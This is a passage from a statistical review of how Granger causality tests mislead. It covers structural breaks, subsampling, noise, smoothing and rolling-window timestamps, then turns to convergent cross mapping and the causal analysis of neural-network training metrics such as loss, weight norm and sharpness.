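Breaks can also hide links. Rossi and Wang (2019), in *Vector autoregressive-based Granger causality test in the presence of instabilities*, give an example in which the coefficient on x is 2/3 for the first third of the record and −1/3 afterwards. The coefficient averages to zero, so the standard test misses the link. They describe robust tests of whether the coefficient is zero throughout, against the alternative that it is nonzero at some point. For US data from 1959 to 2000, the standard test of whether interest rates help to forecast inflation had a p-value of 0.22, while one of the robust tests had a p-value of 0.01. For unemployment and inflation, the p-value rose from 0.01 to 0.07. The robust tests are designed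 to find links that come and go. They would not protect against the shared jump above, because the coefficient on x in the full record really is nonzero there.

Changes in variance are easier to miss because the averages stay the same. According to the Nobel Prize article, the standard deviation of daily US stock returns varied between about 0.5% in calm periods and nearly 3% in turbulent ones. If two independent white-noise series both become six times as volatile during the same tenth of the record, those turbulent steps largely determine the estimated coefficient, but the F-test treats all steps as equally informative. In a long record, the test would give a false positive about 44% of the time.

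### Which remedy fixes which problem

Robust standard errors estimate the uncertainty of each coefficient without assuming that the errors have constant variance or, in some versions, that they are independent. They need a reasonably long record. They correct only the uncertainty, so they don't help when a shared trend or jump gives x a coefficient that really isn't zero.

A circular-shift test replaces the F distribution with one made from the data. The analyst shifts x by a random number of steps, wraps the end around to the beginning, and recalculates F. Repeating this many times shows how large F tends to be when x keeps its own autocorrelation but no longer lines up with y. A block bootstrap instead resamples stretches of the record, which preserves dependence within each stretch. Farzulla and Maksakov used blocks of 25 days for their accuracy measures, and the confidence intervals were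 about four times as wide as when they treated days as independent. By that measure, their 1,841 days contained about as much information as 115 independent ones.

Circular shifts separate any jumps or turbulent periods that the two series shared, so the shifted copies don't show how large an F those can produce. The real F then looks exceptional by comparison, and the false positive remains.

Testing within one regime deals with this directly, but the analyst has to know where the regimes begin and end. *Granger causality tests in the presence of structural changes* describes a method that locates the breaks statistically, then adjusts the test. Testing within one regime also leaves less data. Halving a record of 100 observations cuts a one-lag test's chance of detecting a partial R² of 0.05 from 62% to about 35%. If only the means have shifted, the analyst can keep the whole record by following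 Giles's suggestion to add a dummy variable that is 0 before the break and 1 after it. This adds one coefficient to each equation.

| Source of the false link | Robust standard errors | Circular shifts | Test within one regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence that the lags miss | Yes, in a long record | Yes | No |
| Volatility that rises in both series at once | Yes, in a long record | No | Yes |
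| A jump in both means | No | No | Yes |
| A trend in both series | No | No | No, the models need a trend term |

Farzulla and Maksakov originally based a claim about timing on ordinary regressions that related each of the index's four components to the onset of crises. They removed that analysis after running a test suited to yes-or-no outcomes, with circular shifts to judge significance. All four components were significantly elevated before crises, but they could not tell from the data which ones led and which merely confirmed a crisis already under way, so they now treat the order as unidentified.

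Even the finding that all four were elevated is weaker than it sounds. The four crises fell between May 2022 and March 2023, so a circular shift moves them almost as a single event, and any slow-moving index that happened to be high during those months would probably pass the test. A related test checked whether the index rose abnormally around a given date. Even with robust standard errors, it found a significant rise at about 60% of arbitrarily chosen dates. It summed 41 days of an index built partly from overlapping 30-day windows, which themselves create autocorrelation.

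## How sampling, noise and smoothing change the apparent direction

Overlapping windows add autocorrelation and can also change which of two series seems to come first. Sampling too rarely, averaging, measurement noise and smoothing can change the apparent order too. The apparent direction then depends partly on how the data were recorded or processed, and a longer record does not correct it.

### Sampling too slowly

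Suppose each value in a system depends on the values one step earlier, but the analyst has only every kth value. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Discovering Temporal Causal Relations from Subsampled Data*, put the one-step coefficients in a matrix A. Moving forward k steps applies A k times, so a regression on the subsampled data estimates Aᵏ instead of A.

The table applies this to the earlier worked example, in which xₜ = 0.8xₜ₋₁ + ηₜ and yₜ = 0.5yₜ₋₁ + 0.5xₜ₋₁ + εₜ. G comes from models fitted to the thinned series with one lag.

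| Steps between records | G from x to y | G from y to x | Correlation of innovations at the same step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.59 |

Recording every second step makes the link slightly stronger, because x is persistent and has had two steps to act on y. With ten steps between records, the lagged link almost disappears, leaving a correlation within one time step, which has no direction.

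A link can also vanish completely. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, two series affect each other strongly:

xₜ = 0.6xₜ₋₁ + 0.6yₜ₋₁ + noise

yₜ = 0.6xₜ₋₁ − 0.6yₜ₋₁ + noise

Over two steps, the two series' influences on each other cancel, so each has a coefficient of 0.72 on its own past and none on the other's. The innovations are also uncorrelated. If the noise is Gaussian with equal variances, sampling every second value of this system gives the same distribution as sampling every second value of two unrelated series with one-step coefficients of 0.85.

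Gong and colleagues proved that one can usually recover A if the noise is not Gaussian, because the shape of its distribution carries extra information. Their method assumes that the analyst knows k and has recorded every common driver. *Causal Graph Recovery in Neuroimaging through Answer Set Programming* (Abavisani, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds the most probable causal graph, lists the other graphs that could have produced the same thinned record, and leaves the choice to an expert.

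The spacing of records matters for training logs too. In the K2 runs, an elevated gradient norm helped predict a loss spike only within about the next ten steps, so a log with one entry per 100 steps would miss most of that signal.

### How thinning and averaging create feedback

In the table, thinning never creates a link from y to x. If each value depends only on the step before, and y has no influence on x over one step, then y has none over k steps either. But *On the Sensitivity of Granger Causality to Errors-in-Variables, Linear Transformations and Subsampling* (Anderson, Deistler and Dufour, 2019) gives an example in which keeping every second value turns a one-way relation into a two-way one. There, the next value of the driver depends on its latest random shock as well as its latest value. The driver's full record is enough to work out that shock exactly, but half the record is not.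 The effect's past values also depend on earlier shocks, so they supply some of the missing information and help predict the driver.

Averaging discards information about the driver in a similar way. Let x follow the rule above and let y be an exact copy of x one step later. Now suppose the analyst records only the average of each successive pair of values. To forecast the next average of x, one would like to know its most recent single value, but the last average gives equal weight to the recent value and the one before. The last average of y covers a period one step earlier, so it helps to separate them. With one lag, the best forecast of the next average of x is

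1.06 × (last average of x) − 0.38 × (last average of y)

The coefficient on y is negative because, for a given average of x, a high average of y means that x started high and has since fallen. Including y reduces the forecast error variance by 5.7%, which would give an F of about 30 with 500 averages. Adding more lags does not remove the link. An analyst would report feedback, although y only repeats x. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) credits Tiao and Wei (1976) with the general result that aggregation can turn a one-way relation into apparent feedback.

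When each average covers a longer period, most of the influence happens within a single average. In *Causal Discovery from Temporally Aggregated Time Series*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues show that as the number of steps in each average grows, the lagged relations become purely simultaneous. Their example is daily stock returns, which add up many faster movements. One stock may affect another within the day, and a Granger test on daily returns could easily miss this influence.

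### Noise in the measurements

A noisy record of the driver is also incomplete. Anderson and colleagues proved that if the true driver is autocorrelated and its record contains independent random error, the effect will generally appear to Granger-cause the driver. No such false link appears if only the record of the effect is noisy, because a clean record of the driver already contains everything the effect could add.

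To see how large the false link can be, let the driver be persistent:

xₜ = 0.95xₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

where η is white noise with variance 1, so that x has a variance of about 10.3. Let y again be an exact copy of x one step later. The analyst records y perfectly but x with random error. These values of G use the whole history of both series.

| Variance of the error in x | G from x to y | G from y to x |
|---|---|---|
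| 0.1 | 2.40 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Once the error is about as variable as x itself, the stronger link runs from the effect to its cause. Anderson and colleagues also found that when the noise is small, the false improvement in forecasts shrinks at least as fast as the square of the noise variance, so a little noise is usually harmless. The first row fits this result.

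Metrics in a training log differ greatly in how noisy they are. The logged loss varies with the mini-batch, whereas the parameter norm has almost no measurement error. That difference alone could make the parameter norm seem to lead the loss.

The engineer Victor Solo argued in 2007 that adding noise to both series would not create a link where none existed. Anderson and colleagues found that his proof assumed, without justification, that one of its terms was stable, and Solo confirmed the mistake.

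A better estimator does not solve the problem. *Granger causality for state space models* (2015) points out that after noise, filtering or thinning, an autoregression needs infinitely many lags to describe a series exactly. State-space models, which represent the data as imperfect readings of a hidden process, can describe such series with few coefficients. In simulations, they gave less biased estimates of Granger causality and detected links more often. But the values in the table are already exact for the recorded series. A perfect estimator would still give a G of 0.11 from y to x, because past y does improve forecasts of the noisy record.

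Time reversal is more helpful here. The analyst runs both series backwards and repeats the test. If y really drove x, y should lag in the reversed data. When the example with an error variance of 10 is reversed, G from y to x rises to 0.28 and G from x to y falls to zero. The apparent lead of y grows instead of becoming a lag, which is a good reason not to believe it. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) reports that, in simulations, this check produced far fewer false positives than the ordinary test, but notes that the check's behaviour when series really interact was poorly understood.

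### Smoothing with later values

Smoothing can put future information into a series. Let y be white noise and let x be its centred three-point average:

xₜ = (yₜ₋₁ + yₜ + yₜ₊₁) / 3

The previous value, xₜ₋₁, is the average of yₜ₋₂, yₜ₋₁ and yₜ, so it already contains the value that the analyst is trying to forecast. Rearranging gives

yₜ = 3xₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂

Suppose y is white noise and each x is the average of the previous, current and next values of y. If the last two values of y are 1 and then −2, and the last x is 2/3, the next y must be 3 × 2/3 + 2 − 1 = 3. A model with two lags of both series therefore forecasts y perfectly, and the partial R² from x to y is 1, even though x was calculated from y.

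In the other direction, two lags of y reduce the error variance for x from 0.178 to 0.111. This reduction shrinks as the models include more lags of x, because a long enough history of the averages contains the same information. With the complete history, Granger causality runs only from the smoothed series to the raw one.

Centred smoothing can also reverse the apparent direction of a real link. Suppose x is white noise and affects y one step later, so that yₜ = xₜ₋₁. A centred five-point average of y includes values up to two steps ahead. Its value at time t − 1 therefore includes yₜ₊₁, which equals xₜ, so the past of the smoothed y contains the present value of x. A three-point average would not do this, because it extends only one step ahead, no further than the delay from x to y.

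Filters that use only present and past values are safer. For example, training dashboards often use an exponential moving average, which is a weighted average of the new value and the previous average. Anyone with two successive averages can recover the new value, so smoothing each series separately in this way loses no information, provided that the models include enough lags. Anderson and colleagues prove a more general version. But if someone mixes the series by adding half of yesterday's x to today's y, x will Granger-cause the result even if the original series were unrelated.

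A pure delay, which also uses only past values, can reverse the apparent direction. In Anderson and colleagues' example, the effect follows its driver by two steps. If the driver is recorded three steps late, the effect appears one step before the driver. *State Space Methods for Granger-Geweke Causality Measures* (2015) gives a related case in which delaying one of two series turns a simultaneous relation into a lagged one. Such delays matter in functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures the slow response of blood flow to brain activity. If blood flow responds more slowly in the driving region than in the region it drives, the scans could show the two regions in the wrong order.

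### Rolling windows and time stamps

A rolling window of length W computes one value, such as a mean or a slope, from W successive entries and then moves forward by one entry, so adjacent windows share W − 1 entries. For white noise, the moving average has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 1 − 1/W, or 0.99 with a window of 100. The effective sample size of the averages is therefore much smaller than their number.

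The overlap can also create a strange delay. When the window moves forward, one entry joins and another leaves:

change in the average = (yₜ − yₜ₋W) / W

At each step, a 100-step moving average of y changes because a new value enters the window and the oldest one leaves. If y is white noise, the value that leaves predicts half the variance of this change. Adding the value of y from 100 steps earlier therefore improves the forecasts of a model that has only a few lags of the average. An analyst might conclude that y acts after a delay of 100 steps, when the delay is just the length of the window.

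The analyst must also decide which timestamp to give each window. Suppose a metric jumps from 0 to 1 at step 1,000 and stays there. The table shows the timestamp of the window whose moving average reaches 0.5.

| Window length | Stamped at its start | Stamped at its centre | Stamped at its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 990 | 999.5 | 1,009 |
| 100 | 950 | 999.5 | 1,049 |
| 400 | 800 | 999.5 | 1,199 |

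When each average is stamped at the start of its window, it seems to jump early by half the window length, so a longer window appears to give an earlier warning. With end stamps, it seems to jump late by about the same amount. If the metric really jumps 20 steps before the loss, a 100-step window will show a lead of about 70 steps with start stamps, a lead of 20 with centre stamps, and a lag of about 30 with end stamps. This is one reason the window lengths matter in the published GPT-2 study.

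Centre stamps put the midpoint of the jump in the right place, but they are unsuitable for a Granger test because each value still includes data from after its timestamp. Start stamps are worse because W lags of the start-stamped average and of y are enough to forecast y perfectly, even if y is white noise, as in the three-point example.

For forecasting, each value should be timestamped at the end of its window, when the latest data used in it became available. Even then, an averaged metric will seem to change later than it did when compared with an unsmoothed loss. Using the same window and timestamp convention for both makes the comparison of when they changed fairer, although long windows may still hide a short delay. Repeating the analysis with several window lengths also helps, because a lead that grows in proportion to the window probably comes from the timestamps.

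### The dispute over Granger causality in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued about how much damage such problems do. In 2017, Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon published a critique of Granger causality in brain research, focusing on Geweke's version, which can measure how strongly one signal helps to predict another at each frequency. Stokes had already made their two main criticisms in his 2015 thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*.

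One criticism was that fitting the restricted and full models separately gives unreliable results. If x affects y, forecasting y from its own past may require infinitely many lags, even when the full model needs only a few. The restricted model is biased if it has too few lags, and its estimates are erratic if it has many. The frequency-domain version of the measure can then show false peaks and even negative values, though the true measure is never negative.

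Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, repeated one of the simulations 100 times and confirmed this. In a chain of three signals, fitting the full and restricted models separately gave strongly biased estimates with three lags and very variable ones with 20. They then fitted only the full model and used a state-space method to derive the restricted forecasts from it. The new estimates closely followed the true values and were close to zero where there was no link. *Granger-Geweke causality* (2018) reached a similar conclusion using other methods.

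Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, objected that researchers had known about the problem with fitting separate models since at least 2006 and had already published several solutions. Stokes and Purdon's critique had also wrongly suggested that Barnett and colleagues' widely used software fitted the models separately. In *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al* (2017), Stokes and Purdon accepted that a single fit solves the problem and corrected their statement about the software. They added that many analysts still fitted separate models, probably without knowing the risks. This part of the methodological dispute is settled, but older results may still be affected.

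The other criticism was that Granger causality ignores how the receiving series behaves. In the worked example at the start of this section, raising the coefficient of y on its own last value from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the total effect of a brief rise in x five times as large and increases the variance of y from 3.5 to about 28. But G remains 0.37 if the restricted model uses the whole history of y. Stokes and Purdon considered this a serious flaw, because neuroscientists usually want to explain the activity they observe, such as a rhythm at a particular frequency.

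Nobody disputed the mathematics. Barnett and colleagues replied that Granger causality measures "directed information flow", not the mechanism that produces a signal. Other methods, such as dynamic causal modelling, compare hypotheses about brain circuits that researchers have to specify beforehand. Faes and colleagues also thought the property reasonable, and suggested combining the causal measure with the receiving signal's spectrum to show how much of that signal's activity at each frequency comes from the other signal.

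Barnett and colleagues are right about the definition, but Stokes and Purdon seem justified in their concern that researchers would interpret information flow as a mechanism anyway. A larger G is easy to mistake for a larger effect. The response measure that Cattafesta and colleagues proposed in 2026 only partly addresses this concern. Correlation between the series does not reduce this measure as it reduces G, but the measure covers a single step, so in the example it, like G, stays the same when y becomes more persistent. Calculating the response over many steps would include that persistence, provided that the fitted model describes the system correctly.

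The two sides agreed on many of the unsolved problems. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Misunderstandings regarding the application of Granger causality in neuroscience*, wrote that the "real problems" were non-stationary or nonlinear data, outside influences, noise, sampling rates and averaging over time or space. Faes and colleagues also accepted that unobserved variables, noise and unsuitable sampling could severely impair the results. Fitting a single model avoids the error introduced by fitting two, but it cannot recover what happened between measurements.

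## Why the metrics of a training run are hard to treat as separate causes

Training runs avoid some of these measurement problems, because a team can log every step and compute some metrics almost without error. The harder problem is that metrics such as the loss and the weight norm are computed from the same parameters, so they both change when gradient descent updates those parameters. In most of the earlier examples, x and y were separate things, such as a heater and a room.

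With full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient over all the training data, the current parameters determine all later ones exactly. If the information set includes the parameters, every metric can be predicted exactly, and removing one metric's history doesn't make the predictions of another any worse. So no metric causes any other under Granger's original definition. A link between two metrics can appear only because the logs contain less information than the full training state.

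### A run with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters and the loss is

L = ½(θ₁² + 0.1θ₂²)

The curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes, is 1 along θ₁ and 0.1 along θ₂. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step multiplies θ₁ by 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and θ₂ by 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. If both start at 1, the loss and the squared weight norm N after t steps are

L(t) = 0.5 × 0.25ᵗ + 0.05 × 0.9025ᵗ

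N(t) = 0.25ᵗ + 0.9025ᵗ

| Step | Loss | Squared weight norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.170 | 1.153 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.877 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.751 |

With one lag of each series, both forecasts are perfect:

L(t) = 0.1775L(t − 1) + 0.03625N(t − 1)

N(t) = 0.975N(t − 1) − 1.45L(t − 1)

Neither series can forecast itself perfectly from its own last value, but adding the other series removes all the remaining error, so the partial R² is 1 in both directions. The norm helps forecast the loss because it shows how the loss is divided between the two parameters. For a given loss, a larger norm means that more of the loss comes from θ₂, which shrinks slowly, so the next loss will be higher.

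Two successive losses contain the same information:

L(t) = 1.1525L(t − 1) − 0.225625L(t − 2)

At lag order 2, the norm therefore adds nothing to the forecast of the loss. The norm follows the same equation, so the loss adds nothing to the forecast of the norm. The F statistic is now zero divided by zero, and any value a program prints for it is rounding error. Adding one lag has changed the conclusion from "each drives the other" to "neither drives the other".

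If the loss has k different curvatures, it is a sum of k shrinking terms, and forecasting it exactly from its own past takes k lags. With three curvatures, the norm improves the forecast at lag order 1, makes it perfect at 2 and adds nothing at 3. A real network can have a vast number of curvatures, which also change during training, so any lag order an analyst could use is too short, and some other metric will nearly always improve the forecast.

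### What mini-batches change

A mini-batch adds random error to the gradient. Suppose the first batch in the example moves θ₁ to 0.6 instead of 0.5. The loss is then 0.225 instead of 0.170, and the squared norm is 1.263 instead of 1.153, so one random draw has changed both metrics in the same step. Unlike the thermostat's jitter, which affected only the heater, batch noise can change the norm only by changing the parameters, which nearly always changes the loss too.

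Noise also stops the link from disappearing at lag order 2. If the errors average zero and are independent of the parameters, the best forecast of the next loss is still 0.1775L + 0.03625N, plus a constant. But two past losses no longer determine how the loss is divided, because each batch changes the division. The norm now improves forecasts of the loss at every lag order, and the loss improves forecasts of the norm.

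The size of each link depends on the noise. The table gives exact values for linear forecasts that use the whole history of both series, once the run has settled and the noise balances the descent. The noise is Gaussian and independent in the two parameters.

| Noise variance in θ₂ compared with θ₁ | Partial R², norm to loss | Partial R², loss to norm |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| One tenth | 0.003 | 0.10 |

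An analyst would probably conclude that the norm mainly drives the loss in the first case and that the loss drives the norm in the second. The loss function and learning rate are the same in both cases.

### Schedules as common drivers

The learning-rate schedule affects every metric, and metrics can respond to it at different speeds. Suppose the curvatures are still 1 and 0.1, the gradient for each parameter has noise of variance 1, and the run has settled at a learning rate of 0.1. If the learning rate then drops to 0.01, the average loss and the average squared norm both eventually fall by about 90%. The loss completes half its fall in about 86 steps, while the squared norm takes about 297. The squared norm is slower because it comes mostly from θ₂, which adjusts slowly, whereas both parameters contribute about equally to the loss. The change in learning rate caused both declines, even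 though the loss seems to lead the norm.

The learning-rate schedule is recorded, so an analyst can add it to both regressions. That may not be enough, because the effect of a learning-rate change depends on the current parameters and can spread over hundreds of steps. Weight decay is harder to include if it stays constant throughout a run, because a regression can't estimate the effect of something that doesn't vary. The order of the data can also affect several metrics at once, as it did at the start of the largest K2 model's second phase.

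### The edge of stability

Some metrics also regulate each other. The sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. In a direction with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. If λ exceeds 2/η, the step overshoots far enough to increase the distance from the minimum. With a learning rate of 0.5, the limit is 4, and a curvature of 5 would multiply the displacement by −1.5 at each step.

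In full-batch training of neural networks, the sharpness often rises until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there, while the loss continues to fall on average. Researchers call this the edge of stability. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, models it by separating the slow movement of the parameters from their rapid bouncing across a valley in the loss. If S is the sharpness and x is the size of the bounces, then

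dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

When the sharpness is above 2/η, the bounces grow exponentially. Large bounces push the parameters towards regions of lower curvature, with a force roughly proportional to x², so the sharpness falls. Once it is below 2/η, the bounces shrink and ordinary training raises the sharpness again.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) describes how, on average, the downward force from the bounces cancels the upward tendency and holds the sharpness at 2/η. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) calls the 2024 derivation heuristic and gives a new one, which assumes that the loss has a sharp valley.

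High sharpness comes before larger bounces, which come before lower sharpness, so a Granger test could find feedback between the two. If the regulation is very tight, the sharpness barely moves and the test may find little, as with the good thermostat. The learning rate sets the level around which the sharpness hovers.

The relationship between loss and sharpness also changes during the cycle. *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (Li, Wang and Li, 2022) divides the cycle into four phases. In the first, the loss falls while the sharpness rises to the threshold. In the second, the sharpness may overshoot the threshold. In the third, the sharpness starts to fall while the loss may rise, and in the fourth, both fall. A correlation measured in one phase could easily have the opposite sign in another.

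Other metrics are nearly duplicates. Li and colleagues found that the sharpness and the norm of the network's last layer moved in the same direction most of the time. Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023), in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, show why this happens in a two-layer linear network trained on one example. If the input has length 1, the total curvature equals the squared size of the weights that act on the example, divided by a constant, so the correlation between curvature and weight size follows largely from the algebra.

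These accounts mainly concern full-batch gradient descent. Large models train with mini-batches and usually AdamW, so the threshold of 2/η may not apply to them in this form.

### When one series already contains the other

The two-parameter run is a simple illustration of a general objection to Granger causality. *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (Sugihara, May and colleagues, 2012) argues that the method requires separability, meaning that information about a cause must appear only in that cause's own series. In a deterministic system whose parts affect each other, the effect's history also contains information about the cause, so deleting the cause's series makes forecasts of the effect no worse.

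One of their examples has two species that affect each other:

X(t + 1) = X(t)[3.8 − 3.8X(t) − 0.02Y(t)]

Y(t + 1) = Y(t)[3.5 − 3.5Y(t) − 0.1X(t)]

If X starts at 0.4 and Y at 0.2, the next X is 0.9104. Someone who knows the equations and the two values of X can solve the first equation for the earlier Y:

(3.8 − 3.8 × 0.4 − 0.9104/0.4) / 0.02 = 0.2

The second equation then gives the current Y, so two values of X are enough to forecast the next X exactly. Y therefore does not Granger-cause X, even though it affects X.

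The network that Kalra and colleagues studied has the same property. Let r be the error of its output, y the target, λ the total curvature and c a constant. Then

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ[1 − ηλₜ + c rₜ(rₜ + y)]

A forecaster who knows the equations can calculate the curvature λ from two successive errors and so does not need a separate record of it. Yet the curvature helps determine whether the error shrinks or grows.

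The objection is strongest when there is no noise and the forecaster has the right equations. If the second value of X in the species example were recorded as 0.92, an error of about 1%, the calculation would give Y as −1, which is impossible for a population. With realistic errors, a separate record of Y would improve the forecast.

A linear test on noise-free data can also find a link only because the linear model is wrong. Ghosh, Fatoyinbo and Muni (2025), in *Time series analysis of coupled slow-fast neuron models*, simulated pairs of neurons that affected each other and tested only whether the first Granger-caused the second. The p-values were close to zero from lag order 2 onwards. This agreed with the known effect of the first neuron on the second, but the data had none of the random noise that p-values are meant to account for. The result also doesn't show that the first neuron was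 the driver, since the second affected it too.

### Convergent cross mapping

Sugihara and colleagues proposed convergent cross mapping for systems that are not separable. It tests whether the history of an effect contains a record of its cause. To test whether x influences y, an analyst takes these steps:

1. At each time, list the current value of y and a few earlier ones.
2. Find the other times at which this list was most similar.
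3. Average the values of x at those times, giving closer matches more weight. This is the estimate of the current x.
4. Correlate the estimates with the actual values of x, and repeat with more data. If the correlation rises and then levels off, take this as evidence that x influences y.

The method estimates the cause from the record of the effect. Sugihara and colleagues applied it to Californian catches of sardine and anchovy, which had tended to peak at different times. Neither species' record helped to estimate the other's, but both helped to estimate sea temperature. They concluded that the fish did not interact and that temperature affected both.

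The method does not solve the problem for training metrics. It treats two variables as causally linked if they belong to the same dynamic system, and any two metrics from one run do so by construction. It can also report influence in both directions when one variable drives another so strongly that the two synchronise. Ye, Deyle and colleagues (2015), in *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping*, added time lags to identify such cases. But Yuan and Shou (2022), in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, found that the lag test is not foolproof.

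Trends in training curves are a further problem. Yuan and Shou show that the method can find mutual influence between a wavy rising line and an unrelated parabola. The recent values of the rising line indicate the time, and the time gives the value of the parabola. A steadily falling loss also indicates the time, so two separate training runs with smooth, falling losses would each appear to influence the other.

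The theory also assumes that a system has settled into a pattern whose states recur. In *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease*, Cobey and Baskerville (2016) simulated two strains of a disease, one of which affected the other. When the data included the early period before the system settled, the method found the true link in 19 of 100 simulations and the false reverse link in 21. They also let a transmission rate drift slowly between two values, as a learning rate might. With the rate fixed, the method found the true link in 95 of 100 simulations at one value and 88 at the other, and it found a false link in at most one simulation at either value. With the drift, it found the true link in 71 simulations and a false one in 44.

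In *The limitations of non-mechanistic methods for characterizing pathogen-pathogen interactions*, Kramer, Pirikahu and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on simulated outbreaks of two viruses. Both viruses followed the same seasons, so the season was a common driver. The table shows how often each method reported an interaction.

| Method | Reported when there was an interaction | Reported when there was none |
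|---|---|---|
| Granger causality | 80.6% | 69.0% |
| Transfer entropy | 92.1% | 66.7% |
| Convergent cross mapping | 72.1% | 66.9% |
| Generalised additive models | 85.2% | 27.5% |

Convergent cross mapping was barely more likely to indicate an interaction when one existed than when none did. The additive models, which are flexible regressions, did much better, but they cannot show whether the effect between the two viruses is stronger in one direction.

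### Whether similar checkpoints respond alike

If a few metrics captured everything relevant about the training state, checkpoints with the same metric values should respond the same way to the same change. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) tested this on small transformers learning addition modulo 97. Truong continued each checkpoint in three pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same batches, but one had its weight decay tripled for 200 steps. Truong then compared the test losses 500 steps after the checkpoint.

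The main experiment used 114 checkpoints from 20 new runs, grouped by weight norm and training loss. After Truong removed the average differences between groups and between runs, 93% of the remaining variance in the response came from differences between checkpoints and 7% from differences between repeats. The change in test loss varied by a factor of about 2.3 (one standard deviation) between checkpoints, compared with 1.25 between repeats. So checkpoints in the same group often responded differently, and these differences were consistent across repeats. However, the groups were fairly broad, so checkpoints with exactly the same norm and loss might respond alike.

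Truong then tried 15 more detailed measurements of the weights, the network's internal representations and the gradients. The task was to match each checkpoint with one from a different run that would respond similarly. Adding the measurements to the weight norm and the losses reduced the average difference in response between matched checkpoints by 16.1%.

That improvement failed a placebo test. Truong kept the part of each measurement that the norm and losses could predict and shuffled the rest between runs. The shuffled measurements still gave a median improvement of 12.9%, and 30% of the shuffles did at least as well as the real data. But within a run, the part that the norm and losses could not predict, when left unshuffled, explained between 10% and 18% of the response's variance in runs held out from the fit.

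This is a reason to doubt that a relationship between metrics in one run will carry over to another, though some set of metrics might still identify similar checkpoints. In a check with an artificial signal, the test became reliable only when the signal was about eight times as strong as what Truong measured in the real data. The study also covers only one small task, one architecture and one kind of change.

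### Why coarse metrics can still be useful

A metric can be a function of the training state and still be a useful causal variable. The temperature of a gas is a function of the motion of its molecules, yet heating the gas in a sealed container raises the pressure. In the two-parameter run, moving the parameters so that N rises by 1 while L stays the same raises the next loss by 0.03625. Every such move has the same effect because L and N together fix the size of both parameters. In a larger network, there are many ways to change the norm while keeping the loss the same, and their effects may differ.

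In Truong's runs, three coarse summaries (the weight norm, the training loss and the test loss) predicted about 90% of the variance in most of the other measurements. Marion's model suggests an intervention based on another coarse summary, the size of the bounces. Starting with slightly larger bounces should make the sharpness settle sooner, which would reduce the loss spikes that occur when training reaches the edge of stability.

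Noise can also help identify causal direction. Cobey and Baskerville found that moderate noise made it easier to tell which of two synchronised strains influenced the other, even when the same noise affected both strains. In Yuan and Shou's simulations, Granger tests often needed more random variation in the system itself to work as measurement noise increased.

The random choice of training text is especially useful for inferring causes because it does not depend on the parameters. If batches with many repetitive sequences predict a higher loss several steps later, this is good evidence that something about those batches raised the loss, though not necessarily the repetition. The gradient norm gives much weaker evidence because it depends on the parameters as well as the text.

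## Published Granger tests on training runs

Several groups have applied Granger tests or similar methods to training metrics, and some have concluded that one metric leads or drives another. In one of the most detailed examples, *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) compares the validation loss of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model with the geometry of its recent parameter updates.

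### Xu's test on GPT-2

Xu used 60 checkpoints saved 200 steps apart, from step 13,800 to step 25,600. Subtracting each checkpoint from the next gives 59 updates. Xu grouped these into rolling windows of W updates and calculated each window's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. These values measure how far the updates moved along each of W perpendicular directions. If every update in a window pointed the same way, all the singular values except σ₁ would be zero.

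The main metric, called the gap here, is the ratio σ₃/σ₄, which measures how far the three strongest directions stand out from the others. It peaked at about 1.13, so the third direction was never more than about 13% stronger than the fourth. Xu picked this ratio because, of the nine ratios between neighbouring singular values in a window of 10, it had the strongest correlation with the validation loss (0.87). Choosing a metric for its correlation with the loss and then testing its link with the loss on the same data tends to make the p-values too small. Xu's other rule, which takes the largest ratio in each window and ignores the loss, would have selected σ₁/σ₂ or σ₂/σ₃.

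According to Xu, the direction of Granger causality reversed as the window grew. At W = 10, past losses strongly predicted the gap. At W = 20, the gap predicted the loss, and past losses no longer significantly predicted the gap. Xu thinks this is because longer windows average out noise and capture slower trends. The last two columns of the table are reconstructions, not Xu's figures.

| Window | Direction | F | p-value | Partial R² | Lag order | Partial R² expected by chance |
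|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gap to loss | 3.32 | 0.046 | 13.4% | 2 | 4% |
| 10 | Loss to gap | 54.4 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 71.7% | 2 | 4% |
| 20 | Gap to loss | 11.2 | 0.002 | 23.8% | 1 | 3% |
| 20 | Loss to gap | 2.22 | 0.093 | 24.8% | 4 | 13% |
| 30 | Gap to loss | 3.40 | 0.032 | 44.4% | 4 | 19% |
| 30 | Loss to gap | 10.4 | 0.003 | 28.6% | 1 | 4% |

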